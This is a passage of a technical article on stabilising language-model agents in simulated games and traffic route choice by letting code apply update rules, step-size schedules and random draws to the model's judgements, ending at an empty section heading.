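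Rule 2 could take such scores with almost no change, since it already multiplies *η* by 1 for reinforced options and by 0 for the others. In the worked example, scoring the second option 1 and the third 0.5 would give roughly (0.45, 0.35, 0.20). The step size would still cap the movement, but the model would regain some control over how far the strategy moves, and its scores might vary from day to day for no good reason. With a plain set, the model can be inconsistent only about which options it names. Sun and Li have not tested the version with scores.

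An agent also can't use the set to reject a route directly. To avoid one route out of four, it has to name the other three. Rule 1 then multiplies the bad route's share by 1 − *η* and divides what it loses among the other three in proportion to their current use. This is a sensible result, but the model has to work out that naming the other three produces it.

Sun and Li ask the model to reason first, then give its answer inside a fixed pair of tags, as a list of option numbers or the word "None". The program reads only that final line. The reasoning stays in the history, where the model can refer to it on later days and a person can audit it.

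For the experiments with tolls, crowded buses and different incomes, the prompt also includes an instruction to behave like a human being with bounded rationality, combining perception and intuition with a moderate amount of analysis. In pilot trials without this instruction, the model sometimes behaved like an ideal analyst, working out a value of time, converting each route into a single cost and picking the lowest. A planner may need the instruction to simulate commuters, but it would make little sense for an agent that is supposed to bargain or set prices well. It also means that any human-like reasoning these agents show is partly a result of the prompt.

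### The reply the model never wrote

After the rule has run, the program still has to give the model its new strategy, because the next day's question refers to it. The program does this by writing a short exchange into the history, in which a user message asks how the agent will update its strategy and a reply in the agent's name gives the new probabilities as the agent's own wish for tomorrow. Sun and Li also considered a user message telling the agent that its strategy had changed, but they judged this unnatural because they had just let the agent choose which routes to favour.

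The standing instructions describe two daily tasks, choosing the options and then updating the strategy, but give an answer format only for the first. The program never prompts the model to do the second. Instead, the model's history of earlier days includes a completed strategy update for each day, written as if the model had produced it.

The invented reply keeps the story consistent and the history similar to that of the middle design, which makes the two designs easier to compare. But the transcript is no longer a true record of what the model said. Someone auditing it could conclude that the model had chosen a cautious shift of three percentage points, when it had only named a route and might have preferred to move everyone. Builders who use invented replies should mark them in the stored log. Sun and Li do not report a run with the plain notice instead, so it is unknown whether the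 invented reply affects behaviour.

### Where the model departs from best response

Sun and Li's appendix gives three examples from the simple travel-time experiments in which the model did something other than favour yesterday's fastest route.

In the first, an agent has four routes with costs of 3,880, 3,680, 3,658 and 3,902. A best response would favour only the third. The agent also reinforces the second, because its cost is nearly as low and has fallen since the day before. Both rules then move probability from the first and fourth routes to these two, keeping the ratio between the two unchanged. Spreading the gain should reduce the risk that everyone crowds onto a single route.

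In the third example, an agent has 89.5% of its travellers on a route that took 34.7 minutes and the rest on one that took 34.6. The agent treats the difference as noise and reinforces neither route, whereas a best-response rule would move travellers to the faster one. Keeping the current split is reasonable because the relative gap is only about 0.003.

The second example is harder to defend. The agent has 87.1% of its travellers on a route that took 25.7 minutes and 12.9% on one that took 31.0. It agrees that the first route is reliably better, but declines to reinforce it because the other route's probability might fall below 0.13, too low for "meaningful exploration". That probability is already below 0.13 and, more importantly, the daily message lists the travel time on every route, so the agent learns nothing extra by keeping travellers on the slow one. Its decision leaves the group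 with a relative gap of about 0.026. The instruction to explore all the options may be part of the reason.

This example also shows that the design does not fully separate reasoning from strategy updating, because the model chooses the direction of the change and the rule sets only its size. The model has to say which options should gain probability, so it has to think about the strategy as well as the journey. Here it objected to a probability, which is a judgement about updating. It did not know the step size, because the prompts don't include it. With a step size of 0.05, Rule 1 would have lowered the slow route's probability only from 0.129 to 0.123.

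Sun and Li give one example of each pattern and no counts, so readers cannot tell how often the model does better or worse than a best-response rule.

### Letting code draw the action

A group of travellers can follow a mixed strategy by sending 60% of its members down the south road, but Ines is one person and has to choose a single road. In a game with a few players, each player's mixed strategy has to be turned into a single move every round, and language models do this badly.

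Rock-paper-scissors was the first common test because its equilibrium, playing each move a third of the time, is easy to state. Silva (2024), in *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games*, found that models could state this equilibrium but did not play it.

In *Playing games with Large language models*, Vidler and Walsh (2025) had two copies of GPT-4o mini play rock-paper-scissors against each other. In single games, the model chose rock 77% of the time on average across seven prompts. Adding the word "randomly" to one prompt raised the share of rock from 75% to 90%. Over 1,000 rounds with another prompt, the players tied 80% of the time and won 92 and 104 rounds. Random play would have given each player about 333 wins.

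In that long game, the players chose rock, paper and scissors 87%, 12% and 1% of the time. Two players drawing independently from those probabilities would tie in about 77% of rounds, close to what happened. Most of the ties follow from two copies of one model sharing a bias, which is a simpler explanation than Vidler and Walsh's suggestion that the models were avoiding losses by seeking stalemates.

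Later work suggests that the problem lies in sampling, because a model may be able to state a mixed strategy that it cannot carry out. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It chose A in all 200 calls, but when asked to write the distribution down, it got it right. They measured error as total variation distance, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. Across five such tasks, the average error was 0.03 when the model described the distribution and at least 0.43 when it sampled, even with step-by-step reasoning.

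The training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant seems to make this worse. Jang and colleagues found that the sampling error of one open model family, OLMo-2, grew at each stage of training, from 0.24 to 0.44. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) found the same tendency in rock-paper-scissors, where in some rounds every assistant model tested was more predictable than the raw models ever were. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, does not solve the problem. On one of Jang and colleagues' tasks, a 70/30 split would have needed a temperature of about 17, but the service allows at most 2.

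The failure is not universal. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), most models produced nearly uniform results when they made up random four-digit PINs, although some of the same models produced fair coin tosses in one language and heavily biased ones in another. The bias is worst when there are few options, and games usually offer only a few actions.

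An opponent can exploit this. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, asked three Gemini models to pick one of four servers to inspect, and told them to give each server an equal chance because an attacker was watching. With equal chances, an attacker gets through 75% of the time. The models inspected some servers so rarely that an attacker who knew the frequencies would have succeeded 96.6% to 99.9% of the time.

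*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) separates choosing a mixed strategy from carrying it out, a distinction that Yang (2025) had also drawn in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* Foster gave six models a probability and asked them only to act on it. Three were open-weight and three were commercial (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). When the assigned probability favored one action, even by only two to one, the commercial models chose that action almost every time. Across nine target probabilities, the six models missed by 15 to 19 percentage points on average. When they could request random numbers from a tool, the error fell to between 1 and 3 points, about what chance alone would produce in samples of that size.

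Foster also showed models their own past choices, as a repeated game does, and asked them to choose each action half the time. Five of the six models then switched actions in 80 to 99% of consecutive decisions because they were balancing the totals. All 48 of one model's ten-round sequences contained exactly five of each action, whereas a fair coin would produce that split in about 12. An opponent could predict the next move most of the time, even though the totals match the requested split. A model that draws its own actions can therefore switch very often even when its strategy is constant, and limiting how much the strategy changes would not reduce the switching.

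Researchers have tried to fix this in the prompt. In *String Seed of Thought* (2025), the model writes a random-looking string and then uses it to select a move. In *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025), the model accepts or rejects proposed coin flips, which produced less bias than asking for a flip directly. A program that already stores the strategy needs neither method, because it can draw the action in one line of code.

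The program should make the random draw every round instead of offering the model a tool. Foster gave the models the same random-number tool in matching pennies, where one player wins if their choices match and the other wins if they differ. Gemma 4 used the tool in 98% of decisions when the prizes were symmetrical but in only 7% when one prize was larger. With the tool available, an informed opponent could still have earned 4 to 14% more than at equilibrium against four of the six models.

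Letting the model write its own randomising code is also risky. Gu and colleagues found that such code could return nearly the same result on every call, possibly because its environment reset the random-number generator each time. They propose a sampler that keeps its state between calls. In a game, the program would start one generator, use it for the whole run, and log the starting seed so that someone can replay the game.

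Drawing actions by code ensures that the agent follows its mixed strategy, but not that the strategy is good. In Foster's game, the player who wants to match should choose each action half the time, however large one of that player's own prizes becomes. With the largest prize, the models chose the action that could win it in at least 95% of replies, as people had done in the original experiment. Several worked out the equilibrium first, and one then wrote "But since I have to pick one" and chose the action with the bigger prize. If a model named that action after every round, Rule 1 with a constant step size of 0.25 would reduce the probability of the other action from 0.5 to about 0.03 in ten rounds. The agent's play would then be steady and easy to exploit. Losing rounds might change the model's judgement before then, but Sun and Li tested their rules only on traffic, so their results don't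 show whether this would happen.

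## Choosing the step size

With a constant step size, play under Rule 1 can keep changing forever even when every judgement is correct. In this example, there are two identical routes, and each day the model reinforces the better one, which has fewer travellers. The first route starts with 70% of the travellers. The table shows its share under a constant step of 0.3 and under the schedule that Sun and Li use, 1/(3 + *t*), where *t* is the day, counting from 0.

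| Step size | Day 0 | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| 1/(3 + *t*) | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.51 |

With the constant step, the swings narrow for a while, but the share ends up alternating between about 0.59 and 0.41. With the shrinking step, the share approaches 0.5.

The constant step fails because the model outputs only the name of a route, which is the same whether the imbalance is 20 points or half a point, so the correction does not shrink with the error. For a constant step *η*, the share eventually alternates between 1/(2 − *η*) and (1 − *η*)/(2 − *η*). A step of 0.01 would keep it within about a quarter of a point of an even split, but would take 34 days to bring the first route down from 70% to an even split. Large early steps and small later ones avoid this trade-off.

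Steps that shrink over time also reduce the effect of random judgements. Suppose the split is already even and the model, having no reason to prefer either route, names one at random each day. With a constant step of 0.3, the share eventually varies around one half with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points. With a constant step of 0.1, the standard deviation is 11 points. With a step of 1/(3 + *t*), it is 7 points after 50 days and still falling.

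### The strategy as a running average

Let *p*ₜ be the strategy on day *t* and *j*ₜ the day's judgement, written as a strategy that puts all its probability on the route the model named. (If the model named several, *j*ₜ divides the probability among them in proportion to their current use.) Rule 1 is then a weighted average:

*p*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *η*ₜ)*p*ₜ + *η*ₜ*j*ₜ

Putting in *η*ₜ = 1/(3 + *t*) and multiplying both sides by *t* + 3 gives

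(*t* + 3)*p*ₜ₊₁ = (*t* + 2)*p*ₜ + *j*ₜ

So (*t* + 2)*p*ₜ is a running total. It starts at 2*p*₀ and gains one judgement a day, which means that

*p*ₜ = (2*p*₀ + *j*₀ + *j*₁ + … + *j*ₜ₋₁)/(*t* + 2)

The strategy is the plain average of all past judgements, with the starting strategy counted as two judgements. In the two-route example, the first route starts with 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 judgements out of 2. The model names it on two of the first four days, which brings it to 3.4 out of 6, or 0.57.

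If the model reinforces nothing on a given day, that day counts as one vote for the current strategy, so the same formula applies. The step size still shrinks, because *t* counts every day, including those when the strategy doesn't change.

A builder can adjust the average by changing the two constants in the schedule. With 1/(*b* + *t*), the starting strategy counts as *b* − 1 observations, so a larger *b* makes sense when there is some reason to trust that strategy. A larger numerator gives more weight to recent days. With 2/(3 + *t*), the weights rise steadily from one judgement to the next, and the 50th judgement counts about 25 times as much as the first.

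None of this holds for Rule 2, which adds the step size to the log odds of the reinforced set. Under 1/(3 + *t*), the first judgement adds 1/3 and the 50th adds 1/52, so the first permanently counts about 17 times as much as the 50th. This is an odd way to weigh evidence, because the model has the least experience when it makes its first judgement.

Game theorists have studied running averages like Rule 1's since 1951, under the name fictitious play. In fictitious play, each player takes the frequencies of the opponent's past actions as its belief about the opponent's mixed strategy and plays a best response to that belief. *Smooth Fictitious Play in N×2 Potential Games* (2019) writes the new frequency as the old one plus 1/(*n* + 1) of the difference between the latest action and the old frequency, which is Rule 1 with a step of 1/(*n* + 1).

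Fictitious play averages the opponent's actions to form a belief, while Rule 1 averages the agent's own judgements to form a strategy. But if two agents use Rule 1 and each model always outputs the best response to the other agent's current mixed strategy, their strategies follow the same equation as the action frequencies in fictitious play, apart from the two extra observations at the start. Theorems about those frequencies therefore apply to the strategies that such agents play.

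If Ines and Tom use fictitious play, both start on the north road and both break ties in favour of north, they switch roads together every day. Each road's frequency tends to one half, as in the equilibrium where both toss a coin, but they meet every morning and always take 30 minutes. Two agents that store the average as a strategy and let code draw from it would meet on only half the mornings and take 25 minutes on average.

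### Two conditions on the steps

The standard conditions on shrinking steps go back to Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*. They wanted to find, for example, the level of a treatment at which a given share of subjects respond, when each trial shows only whether one subject responded. After each trial, the experimenter moves the level by a step size times the difference between the target and the result. Robbins and Monro proved that the level approaches the right value for steps "of type 1/*n*". *Convergence Rates for Stochastic Approximation* (2023) gives the two conditions in their usual modern form:

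Σ*η*ₜ = ∞ and Σ*η*ₜ² < ∞

The first condition ensures that the strategy can still move any distance, however late in the process. Steps of 1/(3 + *t*)² violate it because, under Rule 1, the starting strategy would keep at least two thirds of the weight forever. A route that starts with 90% of travellers could then never fall below 60%, even if the model chose another route every day. The second condition limits the total variation that random errors can add, and a constant step violates it. The schedule 1/(3 + *t*) satisfies both conditions, since the sum of its steps grows without limit, though only logarithmically, and the sum of their squares is about 0.39.

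Sun and Li took the step-size schedule from the method of successive averages, which traffic planners use to compute a user equilibrium. *Enforcing Priority in Schedule-based User Equilibrium Transit Assignment* (2026) applies the method to public transport. The program starts with a feasible set of flows and calculates the travel cost of each option. It then computes the flows that would result if every traveller took the lowest-cost option, and averages them into the existing flows with a weight of 1/(*k* + 1) in round *k*. It stops when the relative gap falls below a chosen threshold.

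Planners used step sizes fixed in advance before anyone had proved that they worked. *The Convergence of Equilibrium Algorithms with Predetermined Step Sizes* proved that they do, under certain regularity conditions, if each step is in a descent direction. In traffic, this is a direction that would reduce total travel time if today's times stayed the same. *On the Convergence of the Method of Successive Averages for Calculating Equilibrium* compares constant steps with successive averages. Under the same conditions, a constant step eventually brings traffic close to equilibrium, and successive averages bring it all the way. Those conditions hold in a steady-state model if route costs are a smooth and monotone function of the flows, but the smoothness fails in a model where queues build up and clear.

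If the reinforced set were always the single cheapest route, Rule 1 would be the method of successive averages, with the starting flows counted twice. Sun and Li used that method as a benchmark. But their language model may name several routes, or none, so the method's convergence proof does not apply to Rule 1. They call their schedule "a stabilizing heuristic rather than a theoretical guarantee of convergence".

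A program can check part of the gap. For one group of travellers, Rule 1 moves in a descent direction exactly when the average time on the reinforced routes, weighted by current use, is below the average over all routes. The agent that reinforced the second-fastest of four routes along with the fastest passes easily. The program could run this check every day in a simulation where only travel time matters. If travellers also care about tolls and crowding, there is no single measure to check against.

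Passing the check is not enough, because the model can also stop too early. The agent that declined to reinforce a clearly faster route did not update its strategy at all, so changing the step size would not have helped.

Random errors are less of a problem than repeated ones. Robbins and Monro's method tolerates noise because each trial's error is as likely to push the estimate one way as the other, so the errors cancel over time. But if a language model keeps repeating an odd judgement from its own history, a running average will count each repetition as new evidence.

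### What slow learning costs

On day 50, the step is 1/53, so one judgement can move a share by at most about 2 percentage points under Rule 1 and about half a point under Rule 2. The small step protects the strategy from a strange reply but limits the effect of a correct one just as much.

Suppose half the travellers start on each of two routes, and the first route is better every day, however many people use it. After 50 days, 1/52 of travellers (1.9%) are on the worse route under Rule 1, compared with about 4.6% under Rule 2. The share falls to 1% on day 98 under Rule 1 and on day 247 under Rule 2.

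The disadvantage is much larger if conditions change. Suppose that after those 50 days, roadworks make the second route better, and the model immediately starts naming it every day. The table shows how long each rule takes to bring the split back to even.

| Rule and step size | Left on the second route after 50 days | Further days to return to an even split |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1, 1/(3 + *t*) | 1.9% | 50 |
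| Rule 1, constant 0.1 | 0.3% | 7 |
| Rule 2, 1/(3 + *t*) | 4.6% | 1,043 |
| Rule 2, constant 0.1 | 0.7% | 50 |

With shrinking steps, Rule 1 needs 50 new votes to balance 50 old ones, while Rule 2 needs nearly three years because it gives old votes far more weight than new ones. With constant steps, Rule 1 reduces the weight of old judgements at a steady rate and recovers in a week. Under Rule 2, new votes still have to cancel the old ones one by one.

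A builder who knows when conditions change can restart the schedule. Resetting *t* to 0 on the day the roadworks begin makes the next steps 1/3 and 1/4, and Rule 1 passes an even split after two days. Even with the reset, Rule 2 would need another 50 days. Restarting suits a planner who adds a toll halfway through a simulation, but an opponent in a negotiation or a price war will not announce a new strategy. The program would have to detect the change, perhaps from a long run of judgements in the same direction. At equilibrium between two equally good routes, the judgements should alternate or look random, so ten in a row for one route suggest that something has changed. Every false alarm brings back the large steps and some of the instability.

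A small constant step under Rule 1 is the simpler choice where change is frequent or hard to detect. The share keeps moving, but within a band of known width, such as 5 points for a step of 0.1 with two identical routes and correct judgements. Forgetting can even help players coordinate. Foster and Young's *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* gives examples in which fictitious play never converges, while rules that eventually forget the past and include small random disturbances lead players to coordinate in the long run.

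Averaging a long record is also risky if the game's payoffs change in a regular cycle, as traffic does between weekdays and weekends. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (2021) proved that time-averaged strategies can then fail to reach the equilibrium, even if it stays the same throughout.

A compromise is to keep the step constant while it makes progress and halve it when progress stops, as the textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) advises. That advice is for stochastic user equilibrium, in which travellers misjudge travel times at random and so spread over several routes instead of all preferring the fastest. Small changes in traffic then cause small changes in how many travellers prefer each route, and a constant step can converge if it is not too large.

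The two-route example shows why. Suppose the judgement sets a target share for the first route that is as far below an even split as the current share is above it. With a constant step of 0.3, the share goes from 0.70 to 0.58, 0.53 and 0.51, and settles at 0.5. The earlier alternation therefore came from combining a constant step with all-or-nothing judgements. The graded scores that Sun and Li suggest as an extension might allow constant steps, if the model's scores do shrink near equilibrium.

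### Congestion games and their potential

Shrinking steps make the daily changes small. Whether the strategy ends at an equilibrium depends on the game, and traffic is a favourable case.

Route choice is a congestion game because a road's travel time depends on how many players use it. Like every congestion game, it has a potential function, a single number that changes by exactly as much as a player's own travel time when that player alone changes route. To calculate it, we add up each road's travel time with one user, with two, and so on up to its actual number of users, and then add the totals for all the roads. The potential is 20 + 30 = 50 if Ines and Tom share a road, and 20 + 20 = 40 if they take different roads. When Ines alone moves off the shared road, she saves ten minutes and the potential falls by ten.

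If agents move one at a time and each move helps the mover, the potential falls every time, so they cannot cycle and must eventually stop at an equilibrium. If Ines and Tom both change roads at the same time, the potential stays at 50, so they could cycle. Small steps make simultaneous moves more like moves made one at a time, because each agent's change hardly alters the costs the others are reacting to.

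In *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017) studied two versions of multiplicative weights in a game where two players choose between two resources, which is essentially Ines and Tom's game. With a large constant step, the exponential version, from which Rule 2 is derived, can settle into a two-day cycle. If the two resources have different cost functions, it can produce cycles of every length and chaos. The linear version multiplies each option's probability by 1 minus the step size times its cost. With a constant step, it converges to a Nash equilibrium in every congestion game, provided that the multiplier stays positive and every option starts with some probability.

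The step in their two-day cycle was large enough for one round to change the odds between the options by a factor of more than 100. Rule 2 can change them by at most a factor of e, about 2.7, in one round. However, their players respond to the size of the cost difference, so their adjustments shrink near equilibrium. Rule 2 lacks this advantage because it receives only a yes or a no. In the two-route example with a constant step of 0.3, it eventually alternates between about 0.56 and 0.49. The linear version's guarantee also requires a numerical cost for every option, so a builder cannot get it from a reinforced set.

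Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley proved in 1996 that fictitious play converges in games with a potential function. *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (2011) extended the result to games that are only close to having one. In these games, the frequencies of play end up near the set of equilibria, and they get nearer the closer the game is to a potential game. This offers some reassurance for simulations in which travellers weigh tolls or crowding differently, since these may have no exact potential function. Neither result guarantees fast convergence. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games* (2023) notes that the 1996 theorem gives no rate, and shows that convergence can take exponentially long.

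### Slower play that never reaches equilibrium

A potential function does not help if the judgements are based on too little evidence. Suppose each morning Ines's model outputs the road that Tom did not take, and Tom's model outputs the road that Ines did not take. Ines currently drives north with probability 0.7 and Tom with probability 0.3. Tom takes the south road on 70% of mornings, so Ines's model outputs north 70% of the time, and the average of its judgements stays at 0.7. Similarly, the average for Tom's model stays at 0.3.

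With shrinking steps, the two strategies can settle at a point like this, and which point they reach depends on chance in the early rounds. It is not an equilibrium, because against Tom's strategy the north road takes Ines an expected 23 minutes and the south road 27, so she should always drive north. The models respond to yesterday's action rather than the strategy that produced it. Sun and Li's traffic agents avoid this problem because the daily traffic reflects every group's exact mixed strategy.

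In other games, even perfect best responses do not lead to equilibrium. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) recounts how Lloyd Shapley proved in 1964 that fictitious play can cycle forever. In one version of Shapley's game, two players each choose one of three options arranged in a circle. The first player earns a point by matching the second, and the second earns a point by choosing the next option around the circle from the first player's choice. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each option a third of the time.

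Once the second player has moved a place ahead, the first follows, the second moves ahead again, and they continue round the circle. Each stretch of unchanged play lasts about 1.47 times as long as the one before, because the players have an ever longer record of past moves to outweigh. A full circuit has six stretches, so it takes roughly ten times as long as the previous one. The frequencies never settle. *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample* (2022) simulated a game of this type from Shapley's opening moves. After 100,000 rounds, the first player had used the three options 31%, 60% and 9% of the time. After a million rounds, the figures were 39%, 6% and 55%.

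If two agents used Rule 1 with 1/(3 + *t*) and perfect best responses, their strategies would follow the same cycle. A stretch that began on day 1,000 would last about 470 days. No strategy could move by more than a tenth of a percentage point per day in that time, so a chart covering a few weeks would look flat.

*Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* also describes a three-player game in which payoffs on the cycle can be much better than at equilibrium, so a cycle is not always bad for the players. But a planner who wants a single forecast would get one that depends on the day the simulation stopped.

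Fictitious play works better in zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that the frequencies of the players' choices approach equilibrium in these games, but convergence can again be very slow. Daskalakis and Pan, in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, constructed games with *n* options per player in which, if ties are broken unfavorably, the error shrinks only as fast as *t* to the power −1/*n*, where *t* is the number of rounds. With ten options, cutting the error to a tenth would take ten billion times as many rounds.

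Multiplicative weights behaves differently in these games. Its average strategy over time approaches equilibrium, but the strategy played on a given day may not. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) credits the result about averages to Freund and Schapire in 1999. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that if the equilibrium gives every option some probability, the daily strategies move away from it, towards strategies that nearly rule out some options. Decreasing step sizes did not remove the effect. Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, proved that every constant step size, however small, drives play to such strategies.

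The average strategy is good enough for someone who runs the algorithm only to compute an equilibrium. It is little use to an agent that has to play every round, because an opponent can exploit the agent's current strategy regardless of the average.

These theorems assume that the update uses actual payoffs, but Rule 2 has a similar problem with yes-or-no judgements. In matching pennies, both players should choose heads half the time. If both start at 70% heads and each model correctly names the best response every day, then under Rule 2 with 1/(3 + *t*) the two probabilities circle around one half indefinitely, each swinging between about 13% and 87%. One player's probability crosses one half around day 37, the other's around day 264, and the next crossing comes around day 1,800. With the same schedule and judgements, Rule 1 follows fictitious play and closes in on the equilibrium. By day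 50 it keeps both probabilities within about 10 percentage points of one half, and the swings continue to shrink. The two rules gave similar results in Sun and Li's traffic networks, but a builder should not expect that in a contest between opponents.

Theorists have found variants of multiplicative weights whose daily strategies do converge in zero-sum games. One of these, the optimistic version, gives extra weight to the most recent payoffs as a forecast of the next ones. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) notes that the optimistic version's daily strategies can take arbitrarily long to converge. This version too needs numerical payoffs.

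A shrinking step makes any chart of the strategy flatten out, so a builder should also plot how much each agent could gain by switching to a best response to the others' current strategies. In traffic, the relative gap measures this for the whole network. If the possible gain stays well above zero while the strategy hardly changes, the step shrank too much before the agents reached equilibrium. Continuing with such small steps may take far too long to get there, so it is better to restart from the current strategy with a larger step and see where the strategy goes.

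## Testing whether the separation caused the stability

Sun and Li compared their separated agent with their two unseparated designs on three road networks that traffic researchers often use as benchmarks. The one-reply agent writes its new strategy immediately, while the two-reply agent first names the routes to use more.

Each design ran for 50 simulated days, using DeepSeek-V3.1 at a temperature of 0.2, a low setting that makes replies more alike. The separated agent ran with each of the two update rules and a step size of 1/(3 + *t*). A comparison program with no language model reinforced the previous day's fastest route, using the same shrinking steps. The relative gap measured distance from equilibrium.

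| Network | Agents (one per origin–destination pair) | Average routes per agent | One-reply agent | Two-reply agent | Separated agent, either rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three nodes | 1 | 4.00 | Oscillates | Oscillates | Near equilibrium in about ten days |
| Hearn, nine nodes | 4 | 4.25 | Oscillates | Oscillates | Near equilibrium in about ten days |
| Sioux Falls, 24 nodes | 528 | 2.10 | Oscillates | Settles at a gap of about 0.02 | Near equilibrium in about ten days |

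Where the unseparated agents oscillated, the gap was still well above zero after 50 days. The contrast is large, but Sun and Li report no repeated runs of this experiment, so it is unknown how often an unseparated agent would settle by luck or a separated one would fail to settle.

The separated agents settled about as quickly as the program without a language model, which suggests that the model's judgements were good enough for the rule. A mechanical judgement and a shrinking step are therefore enough to produce the same stability on these networks. A language model is useful only where the judgement is harder than finding the shortest time in a list.

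### Why one unseparated design settled on Sioux Falls

On the Sioux Falls network, the two-reply agents' gap fell quickly to about 0.02 and stayed there. For an average trip of 25 minutes, this means an agent could have saved about 30 seconds at that day's travel times. So play can settle without an external rule, at least in this case.

The larger network probably contributed to the stability. Each agent had about two routes, so it had fewer ways to go wrong than on the smaller networks. Each also controlled only a small part of the traffic. On the three-node network, a single agent controls every traveller, so any overreaction has its full effect on the next day's travel times. With 528 agents, one agent's overreaction can offset another's, as long as they do not all err in the same direction.

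The one-reply agents used the same roads in the same numbers but kept oscillating. They differed from the two-reply agents only in their prompts and the number of replies. The two-reply agents are asked which routes deserve more use and can answer "None". The one-reply agents are asked for a revised strategy every day, and may make changes simply because they were asked to. If so, the two-reply agents were more stable because they were allowed to change nothing, and a builder can add that permission to a prompt in one line. A first test would be to count how often the two-reply agents answered "None" on each network.

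The two-reply agents also did not fully reach equilibrium. The separated agent that kept some travellers on a slower route for exploration left its group with a gap of about 0.026. If many of the two-reply agents reasoned this way, the whole network would settle at about the level Sun and Li observed.

Route choice was also steady in a larger simulation that had no external rule. *AgenticMobility* (Xiao, Han and colleagues, 2026) used an expanded Sioux Falls scenario in which 11,793 travellers each had their own language-model agent. Every day for 100 days, the agents chose a route and a departure time, using their last three days of experience and a short written summary of earlier days. On average, 3.08% changed route from one day to the next (4.03% of those with more than one route available), but 29.45% changed their departure time. The agents may have kept their routes because they were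 adjusting their departure times instead.

Steady routes don't show that traffic was near equilibrium. Xiao and colleagues ran each configuration only once and say that their results do not establish causal effects. Still, their simulation and the Sioux Falls exception are both evidence against the idea that unseparated agents always oscillate.

### Tolls, full buses and three income groups

Sun and Li then simulated trips on which travel time is not the only concern. They ran the separated agent with Rule 1 for 30 days, ten times per scenario.

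In the toll scenario, commuters earn 25,000 Hong Kong dollars a month and choose between a slow free road and a faster road that costs 30 dollars. In the basic setting, about 69% took the toll road. Sun and Li then added a second toll road that was slower and more expensive than the first. Only about 2% took it, but the share on the original toll road rose to 74%. In a setting with a faster free road, adding the inferior toll road raised the original toll road's share from 55% to 66%. This resembles the decoy effect, in which an option that hardly anyone chooses makes a similar but better option more attractive. A standard equilibrium model that combines time and money into a single cost predicted no change in either setting.

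The effect amounts to the model favouring the toll road on only a few more days of the month. In Rule 1's running average, each daily judgement makes up 1/32 of the strategy after 30 days, so a rise from 69% to 74% corresponds to 1.6 judgements, and a rise from 55% to 66% to about 3.5. With an effect this small, the spread between runs matters as much as the average.

In the bus scenario, travellers can take a subway that always takes 45 minutes, or a shuttle and then a minibus, which take 30 minutes in total if the first minibus has room. If it is full, the trip takes 52 minutes in one setting and 45 in another. About 56% of travellers used the minibus in the 52-minute setting, compared with 91% in the 45-minute setting. When Sun and Li replaced DeepSeek-V3.1 with Qwen-3.8-Max, these shares were 52% and 81%, so both models responded in the same direction.

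Sun and Li also compared simulated bus shares with human ones, without first fitting the agents to the human data. Across four conditions, the simulated shares were 43%, 62%, 44% and 41%, and the human shares were 43.9%, 50.7%, 44.3% and 34.2%. Both rise and then fall, though four conditions are few to judge by. Qwen-3.8-Max showed a similar pattern, with 55%, 63%, 55% and 54% in four settings where the difference between a good and a bad trip kept growing. The simulated shares differed from the human ones by 4.8 percentage points on average, which is no better than guessing 43% every time, since that would have been off by 4.7.

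In the last scenario, three income groups chose between public transport, driving all the way, and driving to a metro station (park-and-ride). In the low-income group, 56% chose public transport and 44% chose park-and-ride. In the middle group, 54% chose park-and-ride and 44% drove. In the high-income group, 52% drove and 47% chose park-and-ride. These patterns are plausible for an uncalibrated simulation.

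These scenarios provide little evidence that separation causes stability, because they include almost no unseparated agents. For tolls, Sun and Li show one selected run of each of the two unseparated designs, without the additional toll road, and both runs oscillated for all 30 days. They did not test unseparated agents in the bus or income-group scenarios. The repeat with Qwen-3.8-Max used only separated agents, so it doesn't show whether that model would oscillate if it wrote its own strategy.

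### Voting, memory and profiles

Sun and Li used the income scenario for three ablations, tests that remove one component to see what it contributes. In the full version, a majority vote over ten replies decides which options to reinforce.

| Version | Low-income share using public transport | Variation between runs | Tokens per simulated day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 56% | Small | 448,200 |
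| One reply instead of ten | 56% | Larger, mainly for the middle and high incomes | 46,900 |
| Recent history only | 47% | More outlying runs, mainly for the low incomes | 197,200 |
| Income level only, no other background | 66% | Much larger, mainly for the low incomes | 441,300 |

All four versions use the same rule and the same shrinking steps, but their results are not equally repeatable. A rule can make each run settle, but the runs will settle in the same place only if the judgements are consistent.

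Sun and Li suggest that a bare label such as "low income" leaves the model to fill in the rest of the traveller's profile. In some runs its choices depend almost only on cost, while in others fatigue carries more weight. Details about the traveller's car, rent and expenses leave the model less to fill in. A builder can therefore reduce the variation by writing a fuller profile, which takes almost no effort.

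The result for memory is more surprising, since Goodyear and colleagues saw agents with full transcripts swing between routes. Sun and Li think the full history may help an agent keep applying the same standards. The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of instability. A long history may make runs more alike, while a rule keeps the agent from overreacting within each run.

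### What separation costs

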